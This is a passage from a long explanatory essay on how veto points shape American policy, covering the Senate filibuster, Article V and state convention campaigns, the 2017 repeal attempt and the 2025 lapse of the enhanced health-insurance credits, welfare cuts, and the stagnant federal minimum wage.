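Greene reports that some Democratic senators want to keep the 60-vote rule because it encourages debate and gives the minority party some power. Van Hollen replied in a letter to colleagues that "extended debate is different than blocking legislation while sitting at home". The present rule does let senators stop a bill without saying anything about it. Dahl found more agreement in countries with proportional representation, where parties usually need partners to pass a law. Voters on the losing side in those countries were also more satisfied with how their democracy worked. Other differences between the countries may explain part of this, but Dahl's findings still weaken the claim that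 consensus needs a Senate like the American one.

Defenders also value protection from narrow majorities. A party with 51 seats could rewrite the law, and its opponents could reverse everything two years later. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, called changing the filibuster rule a "double-edged sword", since his party will one day be in the minority again. Dahl doubted that constitutional arrangements do much to protect basic rights. He thought these rights depended on the beliefs of citizens and their leaders, and he found no reason in the 22 countries he compared to think that one kind of constitution protected them better.

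This third argument supports the filibuster much better than it supports equal representation. A country that wants broad agreement could require 60 percent of the votes in a chamber with seats allocated by population. Equal representation does not guarantee broad agreement. For example, senators representing 44 percent of the population confirmed Kavanaugh.

McGowan's main objection to Dahl is that the United States would never have existed without the compromise, so he was wrong to judge the rule only by whether it has a principled basis. This history explains why the large states agreed to the compromise, and a promise made to win someone's consent deserves some respect. But 37 of the 50 states were not parties to the bargain, and Congress admitted them later on the same terms. Their people can fairly say that they joined a union in which every state had two senators and have relied on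 that ever since. Cohen's defence of land held in good faith rests on the same kind of reliance.

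## Article V: amending a constitution that protects itself

Allotting Senate seats by population would require changing the Constitution, and Article V sets the procedure. An amendment must be proposed and then ratified, and there are two ways to do each.

Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote in both chambers, or it must call a convention to propose amendments if the legislatures of two-thirds of the states apply for one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Article V Convention to Propose Constitutional Amendments* (2016), 34 states can now require a convention, and 38 must ratify any amendment. Congress chooses whether state legislatures or specially elected state conventions ratify it. The president has no vote. All 27 amendments began in Congress, and state conventions ratified only one of them, the repeal of Prohibition in 1933.

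### Thirteen states

An amendment needs the agreement of 38 states, so 13 can block it. Every state legislature except Nebraska's has two chambers, and both have to approve. In *How the United States Constitution Contributes to the Democratic Deficit in America*, Sanford Levinson (2007) points out that 13 chambers in 13 different states could defeat an amendment that the other 86 wanted.

The 13 smallest states, which together can block an amendment, hold about 4.4 percent of the fifty states' population, or some 15 million people. (Levinson, in *Article V After 230 Years*, puts their share at slightly less than 3 percent, but that is the share of the ten smallest.) If their legislators refused to ratify an amendment with the support of only a bare majority in each state, they would have the support of about 2.2 percent of the country. The 12 largest states, with about 60 percent of the population,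 are one state short of a veto, so the other 38, with about 40 percent, could ratify an amendment over their objections.

In practice, states seldom divide by size. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have barred sex discrimination by government, had won ratification in 35 states with about 70 percent of the population when its deadline passed in 1982. The 15 states that did not ratify it included large ones such as Florida and Illinois, along with much of the South.

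If the fifty states are lined up from left to right, an amendment that moves the Constitution to the left needs the support of the 38th state from the left, and one that moves it to the right needs the support of the 13th. Provisions that lie between those two states can't be moved in either direction. This gridlock interval is much wider than the one the filibuster creates in the Senate. Such a rule can protect even slavery. Fifteen states permitted it in 1860, and if all 15 still did, they could block an amendment to abolish it even in today's union of fifty. Congress passed the Thirteenth Amendment in January 1865, while most of the seceded states' seats were empty.

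### A veto that guards another veto

Article V also requires a state's consent before it can lose its equal vote in the Senate, so every state is a veto player on this question. Wyoming, with less than 0.2 percent of the population, could keep its equal vote even if the other 49 states ratified an amendment to reduce it.

The original article also shielded the Atlantic slave trade from amendment, but only until 1808. The Senate's protection has no end date.

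Reformers have looked for ways around Article V's rule that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. They might repeal the rule by an ordinary amendment and then reallocate the seats, though nobody knows whether courts would accept this. They might also leave every state with two senators and move the Senate's powers to the House. Either plan would still need approval from 38 states, and the 13 smallest, which are enough to block it, would have strong reason to refuse.

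### Levinson's case for a convention

Levinson, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in *Our Undemocratic Constitution* (2006) that Americans blame their leaders for failures that the Constitution helps to cause. He called its worst features *hard-wired*, meaning that they are part of the government's structure and no interpretation can remove them. For example, judges can reinterpret "equal protection", but not the rule that each state has two senators. Addressing his various complaints would require different kinds of change.

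| Feature he criticises | What it would take to change it |
|---|---|
| Equal votes in the Senate | An amendment, plus the consent of any state that loses its equal vote |
| The president's veto of bills on policy grounds | An amendment |
| Ten weeks between a president's defeat and departure | An amendment |
| The Electoral College | An amendment, though states may change how they choose electors |
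| Life terms for Supreme Court justices | An amendment, on the usual reading |
| One member for each House district | An ordinary law |

Levinson objects to the president's veto partly because of how often presidents have used it. He counted more than 2,500 vetoes by 2007, compared with about 165 federal laws that the Supreme Court had struck down, yet law professors wrote a great deal about the Court and hardly anything about the veto.

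The delay before inauguration shows how little clever workarounds can achieve. For a new president to take over at once, the defeated president's vice president would have to resign. The president would then have to nominate the winner as vice president, win almost immediate confirmation from both chambers of Congress, and resign. Levinson calls this possible but "quite literally fantastic".

The Constitution allows states to elect several House members from one district, but an 1842 law, which Congress reinforced in 1967, prevents it. Without that law, Texas could divide its 36 seats among six districts of six members each, and a candidate with just over a seventh of the votes in a district would win a seat. The House members who would have to vote to change the law all won their seats under the present system.

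Levinson regards Article V as the Constitution's worst feature, because it protects the others and discourages practical people from discussing them. He takes seriously a defence by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argued that a new federation needs a rigid constitution at first, because states that distrust each other will commit only if nobody can quickly undo the bargain. But Levinson thinks the rigidity should have expired. The framers could, for example, have let three-fifths of each chamber propose an amendment after 50 years, and two-thirds of the states, or even a majority, ratify it.

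In *Bring On a New Constitutional Convention!*, Levinson (2023) calls for a convention to review the whole Constitution, arguing that Congress has neither the time nor the motive to do so. American states have held more than 230 constitutional conventions, and 14 regularly ask their voters whether to hold another. Levinson doubts that 34 states will ever apply for a general convention, since the smallest would fear for their Senate seats, so he hopes public pressure will make Congress call one anyway.

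### Would a convention make things better?

In *Democracy Uncaged*, a 2008 review of Levinson's book, the legal scholar Suzanna Sherry argues that he overstates the Constitution's defects and understates the dangers of a convention. She agrees that equal votes in the Senate are unfair, but thinks they rarely matter enough to justify risking the rest of the Constitution. She also noted that the Electoral College had made the loser of the popular vote president only once in 120 years, but it happened again in 2016, which weakens her point.

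Sherry and Levinson also disagree about whom the Electoral College helps. Levinson says it helps small states, which get extra electors, while Sherry calculates that it helps voters in large states. The chance that one vote decides a state falls with the square root of the number of voters, but the state's weight in the national result grows in proportion to that number. A vote's power therefore rises with the square root of the population, which would make a Californian's vote about eight times as powerful as a Wyoming voter's. The real ratio is nearer two, since California has only 18 times as many electors as Wyoming. The calculation also treats every state as evenly split, though in a safe state a single vote has almost no chance of deciding the result.

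Sherry's more basic objection is that Levinson assumes everyone has favourite programmes to enact. People who want government to do little may welcome every veto, at least until they try to repeal an existing programme.

Her evidence for the dangers of a convention comes from polls and state ballots. Between 1998 and 2007, voters in 25 states approved constitutional bans on gay marriage. In a 2007 survey, only 60 percent of Americans agreed that newspapers should be free to criticise the military's strategy and performance. She expected a convention to produce similar proposals and to make further conventions more likely.

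Cass Sunstein, whose critique of *Lochner* focused on the hidden choices in existing law, prefers the existing Constitution to a convention. His New Republic review, *It Could Be Worse*, defends it in the tradition of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British politician who trusted inherited institutions over plans drawn up by one generation. Sunstein argues that the Constitution Americans live under is the work of many minds, including Abraham Lincoln, Susan B. Anthony, Martin Luther King Jr. and millions of voters, who changed what its general phrases meant, mostly through politics rather than the courts. He argues that a convention, as a single group meeting at one moment, would probably do worse and might spend its time on flag-burning or the rights of criminal defendants instead of the Senate.

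This argument is persuasive for phrases that later generations could reinterpret. It is much less persuasive for the states' equal votes in the Senate, which no later generation has been able to revise. Sunstein concedes much of this. He calls the composition of the Senate the provision that most deserves amendment and finds it ironic that the Constitution puts it off limits.

In *Can this Constitution be Saved?*, the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild (2022) finds Levinson's convention liberating as a metaphor but worries about actually holding one. Hochschild, who has spent most of her career studying racial politics, cannot think of any time in American history when a convention under majority rule would have moved far towards racial equality, and she is not confident that one would today. She also wonders whether democracy might sometimes mean equality between groups, as in Belgium,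 where the federal cabinet has equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers. If Congress went badly wrong, strong states might offer some protection. She says she has no settled answer.

Levinson replies to liberals who share these fears that a convention can only propose amendments. Thirty-eight states would still have to ratify them, so 13 could stop an attack on free speech as easily as they can now stop reform of the Senate. He wants liberals to answer bad proposals with better ones and to concentrate on the structure of government, which he thinks causes more trouble than any lack of rights. He accuses groups such as Common Cause, which campaigns against a convention, of a failure of imagination.

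But Levinson weakens his own reassurance. In 1787 the Articles of Confederation required all 13 states to approve any amendment. The Philadelphia convention ignored this rule and declared that nine would be enough. Levinson admires the decision and hopes that a new convention would ignore the Senate's protection in the same way. If delegates may set aside one consent requirement because it is unjust, they may also set aside the 38-state requirement. Even liberals who dislike the Senate have good reason to worry about that precedent if they rely on 13 friendly states to block amendments.

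### Is the rule to blame?

The political scientist Donald Lutz tried to measure how hard constitutions are to amend in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994). He gave points to each hurdle in the procedure, such as a supermajority vote or approval by the states, and added them up. The United States scored 5.10, second only to Yugoslavia. Lutz found that countries with harder procedures amended their constitutions less often, and that longer constitutions needed more amendments.

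In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton challenged the first finding. They argued that indexes of this kind are unreliable, and that formal difficulty does little to predict how often countries amend their constitutions. The rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution was a better predictor. They took this as a sign of *amendment culture*, a shared attitude towards changing the constitution that is independent of any particular proposal.

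A country's willingness to amend its constitution can be measured by how often it amended the previous one, but this measure is hard to apply to the United States. The states never managed to amend their previous constitution, the Articles of Confederation. That could reflect a culture reluctant to make amendments, but the unanimity requirement is a simpler explanation, because New York or Rhode Island could block a change that every other state wanted.

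State constitutions are a useful comparison with the national one because the same people live under both. All fifty states have easier amendment procedures than Article V, and they use them. Alabama amended its 1901 constitution more than 900 times. Some of the difference arises because state constitutions are long and detailed, but Americans clearly have no general objection to amending constitutions. Their reverence for the national one may partly result from the difficulty of amending it, as Levinson suspects, because people come to admire what they cannot change.

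The rule alone cannot explain why amendments have become rare, because the country adopted 12 by 1804 and another four between 1913 and 1920 under the same fractions. Members of Congress have introduced nearly 12,000 proposals since 1789. The historian Jill Lepore's *We the People* (2025) dates the last meaningful amendment to 1971, when the voting age fell to 18. She argues that the founding generation expected later ones to keep mending the document, and that Americans have lost the habit. The most plausible explanation combines the rule with party politics. Thirteen states can block an amendment, and each party can usually count on far more than that, so an amendment that either one opposes will fail. The same threshold was easier to reach when the parties were less sharply divided.

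### When judges make the change

If Article V makes amendment nearly impossible, the Constitution may still change by other means. In *The Irrelevance of Constitutional Amendments* (2001), the legal scholar David Strauss argued that amendments have mattered little since the country's early years, because courts, statutes and changing customs bring about most constitutional change. In 1924 Congress proposed an amendment to let it regulate child labour, after the Supreme Court had struck down two federal laws on the subject. Too few states ratified it, but in 1941 the Court reversed itself and allowed such laws. The Equal Rights Amendment also failed, but by then the Court had used the Fourteenth Amendment to provide much of the same protection. Even a ratified amendment can have little effect for decades. The Fifteenth Amendment promised Black men the vote in 1870, but southern states evaded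 it for most of a century until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act.

Strauss and Levinson are mostly describing different parts of the Constitution. Strauss's best examples involve broad phrases, while Levinson's involve numbers, dates and offices. Even so, "hard-wired" is slightly too strong for the Electoral College. As Sherry mentions, some states have tried to form an agreement to give their electors to whoever wins the national popular vote. A similar agreement could not give California more senators.

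Leaving constitutional change to judges helps people whose claims fit a broad phrase in the Constitution. Gay couples in the states that had banned their marriages gained in 2015, when the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected their right to marry. They would have waited much longer for 38 states to ratify an amendment. Californians who want a larger share of the Senate gain nothing from judges, because the Constitution specifically gives each state two senators.

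Relying on courts to reinterpret the Constitution also strengthens whoever appoints the judges, which means the president and a Senate that gives small states equal votes. Article V protects those equal votes, so small-state voters get extra influence over the main alternative to formal amendment. Article V also makes the Court's constitutional rulings hard to overturn. After the justices allowed a private citizen to sue Georgia in 1793, the states ratified an amendment against such suits by 1795, but no amendment has overturned a Supreme Court decision since 1971.

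Five justices can withdraw a right that an earlier majority granted. The Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in 1973 and abandoned it in 2022. Lepore connects the end of amendment with the rise of originalism, the view that judges should read the text as people understood it when it was adopted. Originalists answer that major changes need the broad agreement Article V requires. But if judges will not update the text and the states cannot, people who prefer its older meaning benefit.

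### Counting to 34 in 2026

Several campaigns are trying to amend the Constitution through a convention, which nobody has ever done. The Washington Examiner's *The Convention of States hits 20. Here's what happens at 34* reports that Kansas became the 20th state to request a convention on federal spending, federal power and term limits. Arizona became the 14th to request one on congressional term limits alone, according to Unleash Prosperity (2026), a group that supports the idea. Another campaign, Wolf-PAC, wants limits on money in politics.

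The campaign for a balanced federal budget is the furthest along, with 28 states by its supporters' count. States Newsroom's *Idaho Senate committee rejects call to amend U.S. Constitution through convention* (2026) describes how it failed to win a 29th in March. Idaho's House had approved the request by 36 votes to 34, but a Senate committee rejected it by five to four, with three Republicans joining the two Democrats. Doug Ricks, a sponsor, said the aim was to frighten Congress into acting rather than to hold a convention. Such a threat works by changing Congress's reversion point, the outcome if it does nothing. If inaction would lead to a convention that Congress cannot control, proposing an amendment itself becomes more attractive.

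Kansas shows how much a vote threshold can matter. In March 2025 its House voted 81 to 43 for a term-limits convention, but the measure failed because the state constitution required two-thirds, according to Bill Sponsor's *Kansas House Concurrent Resolution 5001* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Federal Court Tosses Kansas Law on US Constitutional Conventions* (2025) reports that a federal judge struck down the requirement that November because the power to apply for a convention comes from the US Constitution, not state law. The House then passed a request for a term-limits convention with 80 votes, one fewer than in the failed attempt, according to the Sunflower State Journal's *Convention of states bill clears Legislature following key court ruling*.

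The totals can also fall. The Federalist reported that Nebraska's application for the 20-state campaign expires under a sunset clause on 1 February 2027 if the campaign has not succeeded by then.

Some advocates say the states reached 34 long ago. *It is time for a state to take Congress to court* (2026), by David Walker and the economist Steve Hanke, cites a count of 39 active applications in 1979, of which 30 asked for a convention on fiscal responsibility and nine for one on any subject. Walker and Hanke want a state attorney general to sue Congress for failing to call a convention. ProPublica obtained a draft of such a lawsuit and found liberal and conservative scholars who called its arguments "wild" and "deeply flawed". The dispute is partly about whether a general request counts towards a convention on one subject, and whether applications from 1979 can still bind Congress after some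 states have withdrawn theirs.

Article V does not specify who counts state applications for a convention. Congress gave the job to the House Judiciary Committee only in 2015, and Walker and Hanke complain that the committee has not done it properly. The framers added the convention route in case Congress refused to propose needed amendments, but only Congress can call a convention, so it can block that route by doing nothing unless a court intervenes.

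## Health insurance: when vetoes protect a reform

Once a reform becomes law, it is the status quo, and the vetoes that held it back start to protect it. Doctors in several European countries used vetoes to delay or weaken public health insurance. In the United States, people who gained coverage in the 2010s kept it in 2017 because opponents of the reform could not get a repeal through the Senate.

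### Doctors in Switzerland, France and Sweden

In *The rules of the game*, the political scientist Ellen Immergut compared three countries where many doctors opposed public insurance or limits on their fees. The doctors' opposition was similar, but the results were very different.

The Swiss parliament passed a sickness insurance law almost unanimously in 1899. Anyone who collected 30,000 signatures could force a referendum on a new law, and in 1900 about 70 percent of voters rejected this one. Parliament settled in 1911 for subsidies to voluntary insurance funds. After that, doctors and insurers could often win concessions by threatening a referendum before a bill reached parliament. Switzerland did not make health insurance compulsory until it adopted a new law in 1994.

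French governments of the 1940s and 1950s depended on unstable coalitions, and the doctors' allies in parliament stopped them from enforcing limits on fees. The 1958 constitution let the government do much more by decree, and in 1960 the government imposed the limits that way. Swedish governments could usually count on a parliamentary majority. They introduced national health insurance in the 1940s, and in 1969 they put hospital doctors on salaries and ended private practice in public hospitals.

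Immergut concluded that doctors could block a policy only where the political procedure gave them an opportunity. France is the best evidence for this, because the same profession lost its influence within two years of a change in the constitution. But the new constitution also brought Charles de Gaulle to power, and a weaker president might have used the decree more cautiously.

In *Social Democracy, Christian Democracy, Constitutional Structure, and the Welfare State*, Huber, Ragin and Stephens (1993) tested a similar idea on wealthy postwar democracies. They scored each constitution on features that divide power, such as federalism, a strong second chamber and frequent referendums. Countries that divided power more had smaller welfare states, even after allowing for which parties had governed. The study covered fewer than twenty countries, and their constitutions hardly ever change, so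 it is difficult to separate the effect of vetoes from other distinctive features of countries like Switzerland and the United States.

### Why a cut is harder than a new benefit

In the 1990s the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that theories about how welfare states grew could not explain how they shrink. Creating a benefit is popular, and governments often do it before anyone has organised around it, but cutting one means taking something from people who know they have it.

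Suppose a programme pays $6,000 a year to each of 5 million people, and 150 million taxpayers share the cost of $30 billion equally. Abolishing it would save each taxpayer $200 a year and cost each recipient thirty times as much. The recipients are far more likely than the taxpayers to write to their representatives or change their vote. Hospitals, insurers and state governments that depend on the money will probably join them.

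Pierson expected that politicians who wanted cuts would try to avoid blame, and might hide a cut in a technical formula, impose it on only some recipients, or compensate the people most likely to fight it. He examined Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden, and found that even Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan had cut less than they wanted. He did not think vetoes always made cuts harder. A British government needs consent from few others, but voters know whom to blame for its cuts. An American president can share the blame with Congress.

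### The repeal attempt of 2017

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 made more people with low incomes eligible for Medicaid, the public insurance programme that the federal government runs with the states. It gave many others tax credits towards private insurance bought on new state marketplaces. Insurers could no longer turn away people who were already ill. People without insurance had to pay a penalty unless they were exempt, for example because their income was low.

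Democrats needed every vote they had. The bill passed the Senate in December 2009 with exactly 60 votes, all from Democrats and their allies. A month later they lost one of those seats in a special election. The House then had to accept the Senate's text and correct it in a separate budget bill.

The main benefits did not begin until 2014, so for almost four years the law had few beneficiaries to defend it, and vetoes protected it instead. Republicans took the House in the 2010 election and voted dozens of times to repeal all or part of the act, but the Senate remained Democratic until 2015. A repeal then passed both chambers, but President Obama vetoed it in January 2016. By the time Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency in 2017, millions of people had coverage that they could lose if the act was repealed.

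Republicans had 52 senators, too few to end a filibuster, so they used reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. Under reconciliation's *Byrd rule*, senators can strike out any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to another purpose, unless 60 senators vote to keep it. Republicans could therefore cut the tax credits, Medicaid and the penalty, but they could not simply repeal the rules for insurers. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, also objected to their replacement for the penalty, a six-month wait for people who had let their insurance lapse.

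The table lists the main votes. The estimates come from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that calculates the cost of bills, and compare each plan with leaving the law unchanged.

| Bill | Vote in 2017 | Extra people uninsured by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House bill to replace much of the act | Passed 217–213 in May | 23 million |
| Senate version | Failed 43–57 in July | 22 million, before late changes |
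| Repeal of the main provisions after two years, with no replacement | Failed 45–55 in July | 32 million |
| Narrow bill to end the penalty and a few other provisions | Failed 49–51 in July | 16 million |

The Republicans Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain joined all 48 Democrats to defeat the last bill. One more vote in favour would have produced a tie, which the vice president could have broken.

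One party formally held every office whose consent the repeal required, but it was not disciplined enough to act as a single veto player. The second chamber still mattered, because without the Senate, the bill the House passed in May would have become law. The filibuster mattered indirectly, because Republicans avoided it by using a procedure that let them remove the money but not the rules that the money was supposed to make affordable.

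The organised beneficiaries Pierson describes were active too. Thirty-one states had expanded Medicaid, several of them under Republican governors who did not want to lose the federal funding. It is hard to know how much this mattered. McCain mainly complained that his party's leaders had bypassed the committees and had no adequate replacement.

Five months later the same Congress passed a tax law that cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero. Some insurers and health economists supported the penalty, but nobody received money directly from it.

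### Credits with an end date

The tax credits of 2010 had no end date. In 2021 Congress temporarily made them larger and opened them to people with incomes above four times the poverty level, who would pay no more than 8.5 percent of income for a standard plan. A 2022 law extended this enhancement only to the end of 2025, according to CMS's *Health Insurance Exchanges 2026 Open Enrollment Report*. Many people received both the original credits and the enhancement, but only the original credits would continue if Congress did nothing.

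By 2025 about 22 million of the marketplaces' 24 million customers were receiving the enhanced credits. In October, Democratic senators refused to fund the government unless Republicans agreed to extend the credits. Like Oregon's school superintendents, they tied their demand to a vote that would shut down services people needed if it failed. Republicans did not give in. After the longest shutdown in American history, Democrats gained only a promise from the Senate majority leader, John Thune, of a vote on a health bill of their choice, according to News From The States.

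Senate Democrats proposed a three-year extension of the enhanced tax credits for health insurance. In December, 51 senators voted for it, including four Republicans, and 48 voted against, but it needed 60 votes. A Republican plan to put money into some customers' health savings accounts also failed. The enhanced credits expired on 31 December, although neither chamber had passed a bill to end them.

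The House voted on the extension a week too late. Speaker Mike Johnson had resisted holding a vote, but four Republicans signed a Democratic *discharge petition*, which brings a bill to the floor without the leadership's consent once a majority of members sign it. Peller, Chang and Parkinson (2026), in *17 House Republicans vote with Democrats to extend Obamacare subsidies*, report that the extension passed by 230 votes to 196. AAMC's *House Passes 3-Year Extension of Enhanced Premium Tax Credits* gives the bill's name as the Breaking the Gridlock Act. Thune replied that there was "no appetite" for it in the Senate, and President Trump also opposed it.

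| | Repeal, 2017 | Extension, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress did nothing | The original credits continued | The enhanced credits ended |
| Best House vote for action | 217–213 | 230–196 |
| Best Senate vote for action | 49–51 | 51–48 |
| Senate votes needed | 50 and the vice president | 60 |
| Result | Credits survived | Credits lapsed |

The extension had more support in both chambers than any of the 2017 repeal bills. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a senator could vote for the extension knowing that it would fail. The extension and the repeal bills also faced different vote thresholds, and only the majority party could have put the extension in a budget bill.

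Still, suppose the enhanced credits had been permanent and Republicans had brought a separate bill in December 2025 to end them. That bill would have failed in both chambers if the four Republican senators and 17 representatives who supported the extension had voted against it. But they might have accepted the same cut inside a larger bill that they wanted for other reasons.

### What happened to premiums and enrolment

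The average customer's monthly payment rose 58 percent, from $113 to $178, according to *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026) by KFF, a health research organisation. KFF had calculated that people with credits would pay 114 percent more on average if they all kept their plans. Many instead moved to cheaper plans that covered less. The average deductible, the amount a patient pays before insurance covers most kinds of care, rose by about a thousand dollars to $3,786. A single person earning one and a half times the poverty level had paid nothing for a standard plan with a low deductible and now paid about $82 a month.

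People just above the income limit for the original credits lost their subsidies entirely. They had made up 3 percent of sign-ups in 2025 but accounted for 27 percent of the overall decline, as their sign-ups fell by 44 percent.

About 23.1 million people signed up for ACA Marketplace plans for 2026, only 5 percent fewer than the year before, but many never paid. Paid enrolment fell from 22.1 million in 2025 to 19.2 million in February 2026, according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026).

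The Trump administration blames fraud rather than prices. In *ACA Exchange Enrollment in 2026*, a report for the health department, Nelson, Malani and colleagues estimate that 5.6 million enrolments in 2025 were improper. Free plans let brokers earn commissions by signing up people who never received a bill. In 2024, 40 percent of people in the free plans they examined made no medical claims, compared with less than 25 percent in most plans that charged a premium. The agency that runs the federal marketplace cancelled coverage for 250,000 people who had been enrolled without their consent.

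Some of the decline was therefore a correction. But Nelson and colleagues start with present enrolment, subtract enrolment in 2019 and estimated moves from other kinds of insurance or none, and treat the remainder as improper. They then attribute the whole fall since 2025 to removing such enrolments, which implies that nobody quit because of the price.

The states provide a better test. New Mexico replaced the lost credits in full with its own money, and its enrolment in February 2026 was more than 14 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Texas’ ACA enrollment ‘boom’ didn’t happen after all*. Enrolment fell in every other state. New Mexico runs its own marketplace, which makes the broker fraud harder, but California also runs its own, and Covered California's *Many Californians Go Uninsured after Expiration of Federal Enhanced Tax Credits* reports that enrolment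 there fell by 9 percent. Fraud also does little to explain why people with higher incomes left, since they did not qualify for the free plans aimed at the poorest customers. Price probably explains a large part of the fall, though nobody has measured how much.

The number of people who ended up without any insurance is less certain. *Health Insurance Coverage* (Briones and Cohen, 2026) reports, from a federal survey, that 8.8 percent of Americans were uninsured between February and June 2026, up from 8.3 percent in 2025, but the difference could be due to chance. *Uninsured Rate Rises to 11.2% as Coverage Erodes Before Medicaid Cuts* (Steinzor, 2026) reports a clearer rise among working-age adults in a Commonwealth Fund survey, from 8.9 percent in 2024 to 11.2 percent in 2026. Part of that increase may have come before the credits lapsed.

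### Why legislators write sunset clauses

A reform's supporters often include a sunset clause to reduce its official cost. The CBO counts only the years in which a provision applies, so its estimate for the three-year extension that passed the House was about $80.6 billion, far less than for a permanent one. Supporters have a stronger reason under reconciliation, which was used to pass both laws behind the enhanced credits. The Byrd rule bars a reconciliation bill from increasing the deficit in the years after the period it covers.

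Supporters may also expect the beneficiaries to press so hard for renewal that politicians can't refuse it, a strategy based on Pierson's argument. This strategy worked in 2022, when Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency, but failed in 2025, when they controlled neither.

Most of the 2017 income tax cuts were due to expire on the same day as the enhanced credits, but Republicans made most of them permanent in July 2025 through reconciliation. A sunset clause poses little danger to a policy if its supporters hold power when it expires. To keep the official cost down, Senate Republicans used the tax rates then in force as their baseline, rather than the higher rates scheduled for 2026. Extending the enhanced health credits would also have appeared to cost nothing under that method.

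Sunset clauses can still be useful because they oblige legislators to reconsider a policy that may have been a mistake, or that suited an emergency that has ended. The enhanced credits began as pandemic relief, and the evidence of improper enrolment was a good reason to revise them. But the expiry date did not make agreement easier. In January 2026 a bipartisan group of legislators said they had agreed on measures against fraud, but their talks did not lead to a law restoring the credits.

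A law can have a milder fallback than complete expiry, as Oregon's safety net for school budgets showed. Congress could have written the enhanced credits to shrink gradually if it failed to renew them. That would have given families time to adjust and both parties a less extreme outcome to bargain over.

### Is the welfare state a ratchet?

People call welfare programmes a ratchet, a device that turns in only one direction, because each new benefit creates defenders and then becomes the starting point for the next demand. The failed repeal of 2017 fits this description well, but several other cases do not.

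In 1996 Congress ended the main federal programme of cash aid to poor families, which dated from 1935. Families who qualified had been entitled to payments. The new law instead gave states a fixed sum, required many parents to work and generally limited federal aid to five years in a lifetime. The number of recipients fell by more than half within five years, partly because the economy was strong.

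Vetoes did little to prevent this. President Clinton vetoed two earlier versions, then signed a third that had passed the House by 328 votes to 101 and the Senate by 78 to 21. On the line from 0 to 10, the old programme was outside the gridlock interval, because the House, the Senate and the president all preferred something stricter. Its recipients were mostly poor children and single mothers, and many voters disapproved of it. The recipients' losses were concentrated, as Pierson's argument requires, but they had little power to punish anyone for them.

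Medicaid's defenders were much stronger, and in 2017 they had helped to stop large cuts. In July 2025 Republicans passed large cuts anyway, in the same law that extended the tax cuts. The vice president broke a 50 to 50 tie in the Senate, and the House passed the law 218 to 214. The CBO estimated that it would reduce federal spending on Medicaid by roughly $900 billion over ten years and leave about 10 million more people uninsured by 2034, mostly because of the changes to Medicaid.

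The methods resembled those Pierson had described. Adults covered by the 2010 expansion must generally show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering. This rule affects only some Medicaid recipients, and supporters could defend it as fair. Another provision limits hospital taxes that few voters had heard of, which states use to draw federal money. A $50 billion fund for rural health care offered some compensation to places that would suffer. The work requirement does not begin until 2027 (Minemyer, 2026, *Uninsured rate climbs to 11.2% in 2026*), so Republicans faced the voters first, in November 2026. Murkowski, one of the three who had defeated repeal in 2017, voted for the law after winning concessions for Alaska.

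The bill also combined the cuts with tax reductions that nearly every Republican wanted, so a senator who disliked the Medicaid provisions had to risk a tax increase to stop them. The choice had been simpler in 2017, when rejecting the last repeal bill left health insurance as it was.

Evidence from other countries also casts doubt on the ratchet. Much of the early research measured total spending, which can rise while each person's benefit falls. Suppose a country pays 100 unemployed people 80 each, or 8,000 in total. If unemployment doubles and the government cuts the benefit to 60, spending rises by half, to 12,000, even though the benefit per person has fallen by a quarter.

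Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme avoided this problem in 2003 by measuring how much of a typical wage public insurance replaced when someone was ill, injured at work or unemployed. They found that, across 18 wealthy democracies between 1975 and 1995, these benefits began to decline after a long rise, with major cuts in several countries. Left-wing parties in government made a major cut less likely and secular parties of the centre and right made one more likely, even after accounting for constitutional veto points. James Allan and Lyle Scruggs reached a similar conclusion in 2004 with their own figures on sickness and unemployment benefits.

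These studies refute the idea that benefits only go up, and they weaken Pierson's suggestion that beneficiaries had replaced political parties as the main force. They fit better with the claim that vetoes slow cuts. Britain and New Zealand, where a single party could usually legislate almost alone, made some of the deepest cuts. But vetoes cannot explain everything, even within one country. Around the turn of the century, health insurance and pension reforms in Germany faced about the same number of vetoes, but governments strengthened the existing model of health insurance and changed the pension system much more radically.

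### When a reform lasts

The American cases suggest that a permanent law is safest if its benefits begin before its opponents take power and its recipients have allies whom those opponents need. Veto power protected the Affordable Care Act for the four years before its main benefits began, and the law then gained hospitals and Republican governors as allies. The cash programme of 1935 was also permanent, but by 1996 it had few such allies left.

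The order in which a reform's costs and benefits arrive can matter as much as their size. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, to cover very large medical bills. The House passed the bill by 328 votes to 72 and the Senate by 86 to 11, and President Reagan signed it. Better-off pensioners paid for it through an extra tax of up to $800 a year, which began before many of the benefits did, and some already had similar insurance from former employers. They protested so angrily that Congress repealed most of the law the following year. No veto player wanted to save it, because the organised beneficiaries were demanding its repeal.

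Republicans lost their majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 election. *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes their failure to agree on a last budget bill before they give up control. From January, Democrats will be able to block in either chamber any further Medicaid cut that needs a new law. But the work requirement is already law and will start without another vote. To cancel it or restore the enhanced credits, Democrats will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

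## The federal minimum wage: an unchanged law whose effect shrinks

Unlike the enhanced health credits, which expired because Congress failed to renew them, the federal minimum wage has no end date, but it buys less whenever prices rise. It reached $7.25 an hour in July 2009, in the last step of an increase that Congress had passed two years earlier. The rate was still $7.25 when The Week's *Can anyone live on $7.25 an hour?* (2026) appeared on 1 December. Twenty states have no higher minimum, according to *Jeffries says minimum wage must "be raised"* (Stanton, 2026).

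### What $7.25 buys

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index rose from 215.351 in July 2009 (*Consumer Price Index*, 2009) to 334.980 in August 2026 (*Consumer Price Index*, 2026), an increase of 55.6 percent.

| | July 2009 | August 2026 |
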